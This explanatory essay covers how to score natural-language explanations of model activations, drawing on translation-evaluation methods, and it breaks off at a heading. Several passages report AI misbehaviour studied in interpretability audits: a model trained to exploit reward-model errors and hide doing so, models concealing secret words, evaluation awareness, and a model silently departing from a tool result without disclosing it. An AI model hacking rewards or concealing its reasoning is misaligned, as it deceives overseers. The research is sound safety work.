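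In the tenancy clause example, "The landlord must not repay the deposit before the tenant moves out" contains one major mistranslation, which gives it an error score of 5. In "The landlord has not the duty, the deposit before the moving-out back to pay", an annotator might mark "has not the duty" as awkward (1), the comma as a punctuation error (0.1) and the German word order as a minor grammar error (1), for a total of 2.1. The clumsy but correct translation therefore ranks higher because its error score is lower, whereas BLEU scored the wrong one higher, at 0.77 to 0.22.

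But the result depends on the severities. An annotator who thinks the word order could confuse readers would call it major, and the clumsy translation would then score 6.1, which is worse than 5. MQM averages over annotators for this reason. Scores of 2.1, 2.1 and 6.1 average 3.4, which is still better than 5.

### How expert marking reordered the systems

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to English–German and Chinese–English translations from WMT 2020. For each language pair they took ten sets of translations, including some by people. Six professional translators shared the work, and three of them marked each segment with the whole document in view. Some of the rankings changed drastically:

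| Translations | WMT's original rank | MQM rank |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, reworded human reference | 10th of 10 | 3rd of 10 |
| Chinese–English, human translation B | 9th of 9 | 2nd of 10 |
| Chinese–English, DiDi_NLP system | 2nd of 9 | 9th of 10 |

For Chinese–English, the original ranking correlated negatively with the MQM ranking. Most automatic metrics agreed with MQM better than WMT's own human scores did.

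Much of this reordering seems to come from the translators' expertise rather than from error marking. The researchers also had a separate group of professional translators give each segment a simple score from 0 to 6. These translators also put every human translation above every machine translation, and their system rankings mostly matched MQM's. Crowd workers who used the same scale ranked the reworded reference 5th and human translation B 7th. Marking errors mainly helped to separate systems of similar quality, and it left a record of what was wrong.

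That record shows how an error count can emphasise adequacy without ignoring fluency. In Chinese–English, annotators rated 69% of accuracy errors as major, but about 11% of fluency errors. For English–German, the figures were 24% and 2%. Ranking systems by accuracy errors alone gave almost the same order as the full score. The human translators did worse than the machines on additions, and Freitag and colleagues suspect the translators added unsupported words to make the text flow.

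Experts still disagree. Chinese–English annotators' average penalties ranged from 29% below the mean to 26% above it. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement between annotators of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, where 1 would be perfect. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needs 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

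### Annotation in 2025 and 2026

WMT's recent campaigns use a cheaper method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark errors as major or minor without categorising them by type, then choose an overall score from 0 to 100 themselves. The 2025 annotations, which *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) uses as test data, cover 14 language pairs.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned a contrastive evaluation of all submitted systems, in which annotators see several translations of the same document side by side. WMT's task on detecting translation errors would use these annotations as its correct answers. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested the method on English–Japanese translations. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between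 two annotators' scores from 20 to 17 points. But annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so they may have saved some of the time by missing errors.

ESA's overall score again mixes adequacy with fluency. In Zouhar and colleagues' version, a score of 65 to 80 means both "near-complete transfer" of meaning and "mostly natural" wording. Another recent method, RATE, avoids this. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), its annotators distinguish errors of meaning from other errors and score accuracy and fluency separately. The same paper reports that a language model can now find error spans about as well as experts, for roughly a twentieth of the cost. But that model could read the source, which a judge of explanations can't do.

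### Splitting an explanation into claims

An atomic claim is a statement small enough to be true or false on its own. Suppose a target model has just read this message:

"Dear Mr Hale, I moved out of your flat on 3 January and you still have my £900 deposit. If I don't receive it within 14 days, I will go to court."

A verbalizer explains the activation at the last token as "A tenant asks a landlord to return a £1,200 deposit, which he has agreed to repay. The model is considering recommending a lawyer. A signature comes next." With MQM's penalties for major and minor errors, a judge might mark it like this:

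| Claim or omission | Verdict | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant is asking a landlord for a deposit | Supported | 0 |
| The deposit is £1,200 | Contradicted, minor | 1 |
| The landlord has agreed to repay it | Unsupported, major | 5 |
| The model is considering recommending a lawyer | Not checkable against the text | none |
| A signature comes next | Not checkable against the text | none |
| The tenant threatens to go to court | Omitted, major | 5 |

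The explanation's total penalty is 11, and two of its three checkable claims lack support. The severities depend on what the explanation is for, so someone who wants to know whether the model misread the sum would treat the £1,200 as a major error.

The percentage also depends on how the judge splits the text. If the whole first sentence counts as one claim, all of the checkable content is wrong. If the judge separates the tenant, the landlord and the deposit, the share of wrong claims falls below half. Percentages from two studies are therefore comparable only if both split explanations the same way.

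Omissions have to count as errors. Otherwise, an explanation like "This is a letter" would score well because it contains no unsupported claims, even though it tells the reader almost nothing. An MQM annotator marks an omission by highlighting the missing words in the source. A judge of explanations can highlight words in the input text, but the activation may not have contained that information. Counting omissions fairly therefore requires listing in advance the content that the activation is known to contain.

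### Three judges who see different things

Lek and colleagues evaluate NLA explanations with three separate judges. All three are the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but each receives only the material that its task requires:

| Judge | What it receives | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Explanation, question and possible answers | Whether the explanation leads to the right answer |
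| Source support | Explanation and the text up to the activation | Whether the text supports each claim |
| Writing | Explanation only | Unclear, contradictory or repetitive wording |

The usefulness judge answers questions about 12 properties of the source text, such as topic, tense and sentiment, along with how the text continues and how the model responds. If the judge saw the text, it could answer from the text alone, and even a worthless explanation would look useful.

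The source-support judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and must quote the text as evidence for the first two labels. It accepts reasonable inferences as supported. The writing judge must quote each defect word for word, and the researchers discard any quotation that doesn't exactly match the explanation.

The explanation of the text about Jonn Hart, which invents three real names for one person, fails two of these tests. The source-support judge marks the names as contradicted because the text gives another one. The writing judge can't check the names against the text, but it flags them as incompatible with each other. If the explanation had used a single false name throughout, only the source-support judge would have flagged it.

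None of the three judges counts omissions. The usefulness judge partly covers them, since an explanation that omits the topic won't help with a question about it, but this judge can only detect omissions relevant to the questions.

### Mostly unsupported, yet useful

Lek and colleagues applied these tests to Anthropic's four released NLAs for open models:

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation's tokens in such claims | Accuracy on properties of the text |
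|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

About three quarters to nine tenths of the checkable claims had no support in the text, yet a judge who read only the explanations answered most of the questions correctly. The judge could do this because the questions are broad and come with a list of possible answers. An explanation that describes the tenant's message as "an angry letter about a £1,200 deposit from a Mrs Doyle" gets the sum and the name wrong, but a judge could still use it to identify the topic and the sentiment.

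Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same division in explanations from their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims and compared them with the input text. The text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about specific details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text's subject.

These figures look better than those for the open models, but the two studies used different judges, texts and rules. The 64% may also overstate how well the verbalizer identifies themes, because a broad claim is true of many texts and even a guess has a fair chance of being right. For example, a guess that "the text concerns history" is much more likely to be right than a guess that "the text mentions King Jungjong". A score that counted only the share of supported claims would therefore favour a verbalizer that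 stuck to vague themes, much as a balanced test favours a feature label that is too broad.

### Claims that recur

Repetition is another sign that a claim may be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims made at the final token had also appeared at earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true, so when the researchers read explanations, they give more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several tokens.

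Suppose that true claims recur three times as often as false ones. If a claim about a named entity recurred, its chance of being true would then rise from 28% to 54%, but it would still be false almost half the time.

Recurrence is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. The same verbalizer writes all ten explanations and may have the same habits each time, so a made-up claim that fits the subject can recur too. Themes probably recur more often than details, and they are also more often true. To measure how much recurrence itself adds to the evidence for a claim, researchers would need to compare recurring and non-recurring claims of the same kind.

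### A true claim that the activation couldn't contain

A judge who compares claims with the text can give a verbalizer credit for a lucky guess. Given an activation from Dingeto's synthetic story about Mia, one verbalizer correctly wrote that she goes on to juggle, although the story had not yet mentioned any activity at that point. A judge checking the claim against the complete story would have marked it correct.

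Lek and colleagues avoid this mistake by giving the judge only the text before the activation and by excluding predictions. They can't rule out the same mistake for details the model has already read. A verbalizer might write "£900" only because it is a common deposit, and the judge would find the figure in the letter.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a correct claim as unsupported, which could happen with the secret words that Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named. A rate of unsupported claims counts such discoveries together with inventions. These discoveries are probably rare in ordinary web text, but finding them is the purpose of auditing a model with hidden aims.

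### Claims about the model's thinking

The source-support judge skips claims about hidden computation, so the rates of 76% to 93% don't cover the claims auditors care about most. Those claims could be more or less reliable than claims about the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one such claim, that Claude Opus 4.6 believes it is being evaluated. They couldn't observe the belief, so they created situations in which it should be stronger or weaker. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if the explanation of at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens expressed awareness of an evaluation.

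Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts met this standard, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. More than 5% of transcripts met it on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. In another experiment, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the explanations changed accordingly on all six evaluations. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same.

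These results support the general trend, but they can't verify any single explanation. The first and third experiments changed the text as well as the presumed belief, so the NLA may have been responding to a prompt that looked like a test. In the second, the researchers altered the activations at every layer, including the one the NLA explains, so the NLA may just have described what they added. They recommend using the measure only for comparisons, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time.

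### When the judge is wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their Haiku judge as generally reliable but sometimes mistaken. One of their examples of a false claim may be such a mistake. They counted the NLA's claim about the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* as false, but that name is the Korean title of the *Annals of the Joseon Dynasty*. A training-data sample they print elsewhere uses the English title.

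That passage describes a purge of officials in 1519, during the reign of King Jungjong. The researchers also quote an NLA claim about a historical figure named Jungjong as an example of an entity claim, so the judged text may be the same passage or a related one. If the judged text names the annals in English, the NLA's claim was correct and the judge failed to recognise a translated title. If it mentions only Korean records in general, the judge's verdict was correct. The case is unresolved because the connection between the two passages is an inference.

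A judge that must quote its evidence could be especially prone to this mistake, because the Korean title doesn't match any words in an English text. Paraphrases, abbreviations and inferences that need outside knowledge carry the same risk.

Such errors affect single verdicts more than overall rates. Suppose that the text supports 100 of 1,000 claims. The judge accepts 90 of those, but also 45 of the 900 unsupported claims. It therefore marks 86.5% of claims as unsupported, close to the true 90%, but a third of the 135 claims it accepts are unsupported. Modest judge error therefore can't account for the high rates that Lek and colleagues found, but someone who kept only the claims marked as supported would still keep many unsupported ones.

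### Checks with sparse features

Claims about an activation need evidence from the activation itself, such as whether the features of a sparse autoencoder agree with the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement, but said agreement was hard to measure because NLA claims tend to be more specific than the concepts that features capture. For example, an active feature for Korean history would support an explanation's theme, but not its claim about a particular king. The feature's label may also be wrong or too broad.

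Features were more informative in a case where the researchers traced their effects on the output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that answer.

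To test this, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the output. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model was reading the problem, and it contributed more to the final answer than the feature for the tool's 492. This evidence supports the claim about the model's thinking, and a comparison with the transcript could not have provided it. This method takes much more work than asking a judge, so it suits a few important claims better than thousands of routine ones.

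### Checks with probes

A linear probe can check a specific claim with fewer resources. The researcher fits it on activations whose content is known, then compares the probe's output on a new activation with the explanation's claim. A probe has no general knowledge, so it can't fill a gap with a likely detail as a verbalizer can. But it needs labelled examples of the relevant content, so it can't check a claim that nobody anticipated.

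Dingeto tried this on the synthetic stories, flagging a claim whenever a probe contradicted it with more than 90% confidence. For a normally trained target model, the verbalizer made 1,200 claims about things the model had already read, and 733 were false. The probes flagged only 27 of them, all correctly. For 63% of the claims, the probes' confidence was too low to decide.

The difficulty is at least as great on real text. For 316 false claims by the released Qwen NLA, Dingeto looked for the true value in the model's activations. At the layer the NLA explains, the true value was among a linear probe's 50 most likely words only 4.7% of the time. The model's own output step did worse at the same layer (0.6%), though it reached 10.1% at a later one. If a probe can't find the true value, it usually can't show that the stated value is wrong.

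### RECAP

RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), Dingeto's method of training the target model to keep chosen facts readable, addresses this problem. The training program adds linear decoders called heads and minimises

L = L_LM + w × L_heads,

where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, L_heads measures the decoders' errors and w sets how much those errors matter. The facts come from the text itself and not from an explanation, so a verbalizer and reconstructor can't satisfy the heads with a private code.

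The choice of facts matters. In one run with Pythia-160M, the heads had to detect which of 512 words had occurred recently. Most of the words were absent most of the time, so the heads achieved a low loss by nearly always predicting "absent", and the activations became no more readable. Giving the rare positive cases more weight fixed the problem. Dingeto discovered the failure by testing with new probes that played no part in training, and all the results below use such probes.

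With 64 words, the method raised the loss for predicting text by 0.010, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The following table shows how well a new probe then ranked true claims above false ones in the verbalizer's explanations. The measure is AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Claims tested | Ordinary training | RECAP |
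|---|---|---|
| The verbalizer's own claims about the chosen words | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| False words picked to keep the reconstruction score high | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| The same test on words that RECAP hadn't covered | 0.59 | 0.55 |

On the verbalizer's own claims, the ordinary model's probe scores 0.82, so a probe can be somewhat useful without special training. It stops being useful when someone chooses false words that the reconstructor barely penalizes, while the RECAP probe still detects them. The last row confirms that RECAP does not protect against words outside its list.

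Knowing in advance which words matter also lets an auditor count omissions. The verbalizer for the RECAP model mentioned 29% of the chosen words that were present, compared with 7% for the ordinary model's verbalizer. Since the probes could read these words reliably from the RECAP model's activations, most of the missing 71% were probably real omissions. When the probes were set to find the same share of the words as the verbalizer, about 80% of their answers were right, compared with 44% to 63% for the verbalizer across several versions. An auditor could therefore use the explanation to choose what to check, then use the probes to check it.

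The readability fades during ordinary fine-tuning without the heads. The average AUC for detecting the chosen words fell from 0.99 to 0.84 after 250 steps and to 0.80 after 2,000, close to the ordinary model's 0.78. Applying the heads at every tenth step preserved more of the readability. A developer would therefore have to keep using RECAP through all later training.

Content that can be read from an activation may have little effect on the model's behaviour. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed, so an explanation could pass every check against the activation without explaining the output.

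## Testing whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model

Researchers can also score an explanation's adequacy by how well it lets a reader answer questions they couldn't answer without it. Nobody has to read the activation, as long as the experimenter can find the right answers some other way. Translation researchers were already running tests of this kind in the 1960s.

### Asking questions about a translation

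Pfafflin (1965), in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, gave engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories eight passages from a Russian journal of electrical engineering, some translated by people and others by an IBM system. Two engineers had written 41 multiple-choice questions from the Russian originals, and a group of 27 first tried to answer them without reading any translation. They averaged more than the 10.25 correct answers expected from guessing, because they already knew something about the subject.

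| What the readers had | Correct answers out of 41 |
|---|---|
| No translation | 14.6 |
| Machine translation, answering from memory | 28.4 |
| Human translation, answering from memory | 32.7 |
| Machine translation, free to look back | 32.2 |
| Human translation, free to look back | 34.1 |

Compared with having no translation, the machine translations gave readers about three quarters of the benefit of the human ones, and nine tenths when readers could look back. Yet of the readers who were asked, 87% called the human translations adequate in themselves, and only 10% said this of the machine translations. Pfafflin thought that bad grammar had put readers off and that the machine translations took more effort to understand. Readers spent 4.6 minutes on each machine-translated passage and 3.7 on each human-translated one. They therefore underrated clumsy text that contained most of the information.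 Readers also make the opposite mistake of overrating smooth text that is wrong.

Tomita (1992), in *Application of the TOEFL Test to the Evaluation of English-Japanese MT*, used existing questions. Three commercial systems translated the reading section of an English examination into Japanese, and 60 Japanese students took the translated versions. But most such tests needed people to write the questions and check the answers, so researchers largely replaced them with simple ratings.

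Language models can now do that work. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which one model writes questions about the source or a reference translation, and a model then answers them from the translation under test. The score is the average similarity between these answers and those obtained from the source or reference. On 180 pairs of translated literary paragraphs, the best version of the method agreed with experts' preferences 65.0% of the time, compared with 62.2% for COMET, a difference of only five pairs. On a second collection, drawn from novels in three languages, a language model that marked errors directly did better than the question-based method.

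The choice of question determines whether the test can detect a wrong translation. For the tenancy clause, the answer to "Does the landlord have to repay the deposit before the tenant moves out?" is "no" under both the correct translation and the wrong one. The answer to "May the landlord repay the deposit early?" is "yes" under the correct translation but "no" under the one with "must not". A question writer who sees the competing translations is more likely to think of the second question, and showing the competing translations to GPT-4o raised its agreement with the experts from 59.4% to 65.0%.

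But showing the translations to the model that wrote the questions also created a bias. The model supplied an answer with each question, often copied from whichever translation came first. When the worse translation came first, the score picked the better one less often than chance. Fernandes and colleagues reduced the bias by answering every question again from the reference or source alone.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, tested whether such answers depend more on meaning than on polish. They planted errors in translations of English texts about COVID-19, translated the results back into English, and compared a model's answers based on the original with its answers based on the back-translation. The overlap in wording between the answers averaged 0.815 out of 1 after misspellings and 0.496 after changes of meaning. Part of the higher score for misspellings may be due to the back-translation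 correcting some of them.

### Questions that the topic can't answer

A rough idea of the subject is often enough to answer questions about an activation's source text. Lek and colleagues therefore also use the paired texts mentioned earlier, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", which give different answers to "Who lent the book?" The explanation of one text serves as a hard negative for the other, meaning a wrong explanation that is difficult to tell from the right one. If y is the correct answer, the hard-negative separation is

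S = log [ p(y | matched explanation) / p(y | hard-negative explanation) ],

where p is the probability that a judge gives to y after reading only that explanation. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Here are three possible results for the book:

| What the explanations contain | p(y), matched | p(y), hard negative | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mention only that someone lent a book | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
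| Each names the right lender for its own text | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Each names the wrong lender for its own text | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.2 |

Anything the two explanations share, such as the topic, affects both probabilities equally and cancels out. The researchers paired texts by shared wording and wrote one question for each of the 658 pairs. The judge answered each question twice, with the options in a different order each time, which cancels any preference for the letter A or B.

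Average separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred steps of reconstruction training. The researchers split it into the benefit of the right explanation and the harm done by the wrong one, measuring each against the judge's probability with no explanation, which was 0.5. The benefit reached 0.31 to 0.49 nats and the harm 0.91 to 1.86. Some of this imbalance comes from the formula. The probability can only rise from 0.5 to 1, so the benefit can't exceed log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the harm has no upper limit.

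When there are only two options and each explanation is its partner's hard negative, the average separation equals the average log-odds that the judge gives the right answer after reading the right explanation. The typical odds therefore rose from roughly 2:1 or 3:1 to between 3:1 and 11:1. A few very confident answers can raise the average log-odds a lot, so it helps to also report the share of correct answers.

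A high separation shows that the explanation contains specific information about the text. But anyone could answer the question perfectly from the sentence about Alice and Bob. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full input would probably pass their evaluations easily too, so they use the scores only to compare NLAs with one another. Testing whether explanations tell a reader anything new requires questions that can't be answered from the text alone.

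### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, produced such questions by experimenting on models that behaved oddly. Their pipeline is called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits:

1. The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
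2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out unexpected behaviour, and fixes a yes-or-no question for recognising it.
3. An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It repeats this with roughly 10 to 15 different edits.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's account of the cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, the model wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Removing the rest of the script made almost no difference. The names "max" and "min" apparently caused the mistake.

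The researchers turn these experiments into claims that an edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard everything in between. Renaming the parameters, for example, gives a true claim. The false claims are also believable, because the agent considered those edits promising enough to test. Every label comes from counting answers, so nobody has to decide whether an explanation of the behaviour is correct.

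A predictor, normally Claude Opus 4.8, then estimates the probability that each claim is true. The baseline predictor sees only the transcript and the claim, which makes it the text-only control for this test. Other predictors can also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle answers the predictor's questions about the activations in a chosen part of the transcript.
- An NLA explains the activations at up to 32 tokens per call.
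- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features, with their labels, at up to 32 tokens per call.

The predictor can't edit the prompt or alter the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment. The next table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | NLA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
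| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse at predicting. The tools also gave no advantage on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Allowing more calls or tokens made no difference, nor did having Claude Fable 5 improve the prompts overnight. On short transcripts, the researchers gave the predictor an NLA explanation of every token, so that it couldn't choose the wrong tokens, but this didn't help either.

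There was probably some room to improve on predictions made from the transcript. When the researchers skipped their quality filters, two Qwen models trained on earlier CHIVE results predicted their own behaviour slightly better than Opus did from the transcript, by 0.015 and 0.033 in AUC. The tools gave no advantage on the unfiltered claims about Gemma. But the transcript may already contain everything that anyone could use to predict these results. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some edits may have effects that are impossible to foresee.

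### Why the explanations didn't help

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With NLA explanations, Opus reversed its prediction on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. More than four fifths of these reversals were to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

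Two cases from earlier runs show how this happens. In the first, a user asked for a small model to run a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA explanations didn't mention the difference between models that can and can't generate text, so the predictor lowered its probability that the reminder would matter from 0.50 to 0.25. This was a change in the right direction, because Gemma kept recommending the same kind of model.

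The other prompt asked for a script based on the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and Gemma wrote about the actor's secret charity work. The explanation at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television programme. Because the explanation didn't link the word to charity, the predictor again inferred that the word didn't matter, and lowered the probability that it did from 0.34 to 0.20. That inference was right for the earlier prompt but wrong for this one, since replacing "Crew" with "Fans" made the charity story disappear.

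NLA explanations usually omit causes. For most claims, the tools described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge search the NLA explanations that the predictor had consulted for an explicit statement that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. The judge found one for 3 of the 479 claims (0.6%) in which the edit had changed the behaviour. Searching the explanations of every token raised the share to only 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUC by just 0.001.

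The 0.6% figure may be somewhat low, because the researchers checked only the passages the judge had flagged, which exposes false alarms but not misses. A judge can miss even a consistent signal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood gave a judge pairs of explanations and asked which came from a run where outside influence had changed the model's answer. The judge was right only 43% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for another, even when one otherwise unused word appeared in every correct choice and in no wrong one. Nobody had told that judge to look for the word, however, and a sentence stating a cause should be easier to recognise. The lack of improvement in prediction doesn't depend on the judge used for the 0.6% figure.

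Sood's main audit reached a similar result without a judge. It put survey questions to a Qwen and a Gemma model with and without pressure, such as a statement that most people chose option C. A simple classifier using the words of the NLA explanations recovered the model's answer almost perfectly (an AUC of at least 0.98) and the direction of the pressure fairly well (at least 0.81, where there was enough data to measure it). It was much worse at recovering whether the pressure had changed the answer (0.58 to 0.60).

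At least some of the missing information was in the activations. When the pressure was a supposed majority opinion, a linear probe on the same activations reached 0.86. The probe was trained on exactly this question, so the comparison doesn't show that a verbalizer should have done as well. On another dataset, the explanations predicted the change much better (0.83 to 0.92), but that dataset has only 32 distinct claims, and the classifier may have benefited from wording shared by many examples.

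Sood also added to each explanation a sentence stating whether the pressure had worked. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one. If this holds more generally, reconstruction training does not reward the verbalizer for mentioning the connection, even when the activation contains it.

### Where explanations did help

The best positive evidence comes from an audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier researchers had trained it to give answers that score highly with its reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. They first trained Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 errors reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so.

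Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different sets of tools and asked them to find the root cause of a model's odd habits. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew these habits exploited known errors in reward models. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found an NLA explanation that linked the chocolate to known reward model biases. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

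The documents about the Oxford study were not in the NLA's training data either. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had the study in its own weights and may have supplied the connection from them rather than from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, since the explanation led to a true conclusion about the model, but it weakens any claim that the activation contained the connection.

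The advantage had other limits. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included the invented study, did just as well without an NLA. The NLA did help agents that could search all the training data, because they mostly searched data from later stages. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. The researchers also extended an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which suits the question but makes the results hard to compare with earlier audits.

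The other positive result is the measurement of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier, which changed as predicted in all three experiments. Someone who read only the prompts could probably have predicted two of those results, because exam questions look like tests and the more realistic prompts look less like them. For example, the researchers rewrote one chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The remaining experiment altered the activations and left the prompt unchanged, so it is the only one where the explanations clearly provided information missing from the text.

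An auditor could instead ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model that rereads the whole conversation may draw a conclusion it hadn't reached while answering, and because a deceptive model may lie. Their reasons are sensible, but they haven't compared the two methods directly.

### How both results can hold

The audit and CHIVE involve different kinds of causes. Narrow training on an unusual habit tends to leave traces that stand out because they are unrelated to the conversation. For example, an explanation that mentions reward models when the conversation is about an omelette recipe gives the auditor an immediate lead. The same approach worked on models trained to hide a secret word, where researchers looked for active concepts that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

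In CHIVE, the cause is usually part of the prompt. An explanation that mentions "max" and "min" repeats words the predictor already has, along with everything else in the script that might have caused the error. To help the predictor, an explanation must identify which detail mattered, and NLA explanations almost never do.

The tasks also reward different things. An auditing agent can read many explanations, pick a promising one, and test it by talking to the model. One useful lead among fifty may be enough, and the bad leads only waste time. CHIVE scores a probability for every claim, so misleading explanations lower the tool's score as much as helpful ones raise it. An NLA could therefore be good for finding hypotheses but useless for deciding between them.

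Karvonen and colleagues doubt that NLAs are often needed to find hypotheses either. They took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with an NLA, including the Russian reply to an English prompt and Opus ignoring the tool result. Karvonen and colleagues described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The NLA's explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every combination of model and behaviour, and in all 10 for most combinations.

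The people who wrote these descriptions already knew the causes, which may have influenced what they mentioned. And when one of three guesses is right, the auditor still has to find out which. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about success stories, because an explanation can lead researchers to the truth in a case where a capable model would have suggested the same idea for much less money. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may still be valuable for scanning large numbers of transcripts, or for finding an implanted habit when there may be no odd behaviour to describe yet.

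### The score depends on the reader

An explanation may help one reader and mislead another. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen models to explain their own behaviour in prose, then gave the explanations to five readers ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations improved the weakest readers' predictions of how edits would change the behaviour, but made the strongest readers' predictions worse. The strong readers already predicted well from the transcript, and the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These explanations were the models' own accounts of themselves, not a verbalizer's output, but any score based on usefulness can change with the reader.

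An explanation's measured benefit can shrink as readers get better at inferring answers from the text alone, even if the explanation stays the same. A score of zero may therefore mean that the explanation is empty, or that it is accurate but the reader didn't need it.

A bad explanation can also look useful by luck. In CHIVE, NLA explanations made the predictor favour "no effect" whether or not that was true. With 682 true claims and 612 false ones, this lowered overall accuracy from about 73.5% to 71.5%. If four fifths of the claims had been false, the same changes in accuracy on true and false claims would have raised the total from 73.8% to 77.4%, making the NLA appear to help. AUC is safer than accuracy here because it doesn't change with the proportion of true claims or when every probability falls by the same amount.

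Anyone who can edit a prompt can run the experiment instead of relying on an explanation to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues intend CHIVE as a stand-in for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. If a tool fails on questions with known answers, there is little reason to trust it on these. But CHIVE covers only causes that someone can add to or remove from a prompt, which may not include a hidden aim.

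## A scoring procedure that puts content before phrasing

No standard procedure exists for scoring explanations of activations. The one below is a proposal based on evidence from translation and interpretability, and nobody has tested its steps together.

1. Rewrite each explanation as a list of plain claims, remove repetitions, and show the judge only the list.
2. Score the list for precision (the share of its checkable claims that are supported) and recall (the share of known facts it recovers). A known fact is one that the researcher has independent evidence the activation contains.
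3. Score an explanation written from the text alone in the same way, and compare the two fact by fact.
4. Score the list against the known facts of an unrelated activation, then of a similar one. The score should fall both times.
5. Check a random sample of claims with a probe or an intervention.
6. Rate fluency separately, and never let it make up for false or missing content.
7. Keep the final scorer out of training, and out of any choice between outputs or training runs.

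### Two explanations of one activation

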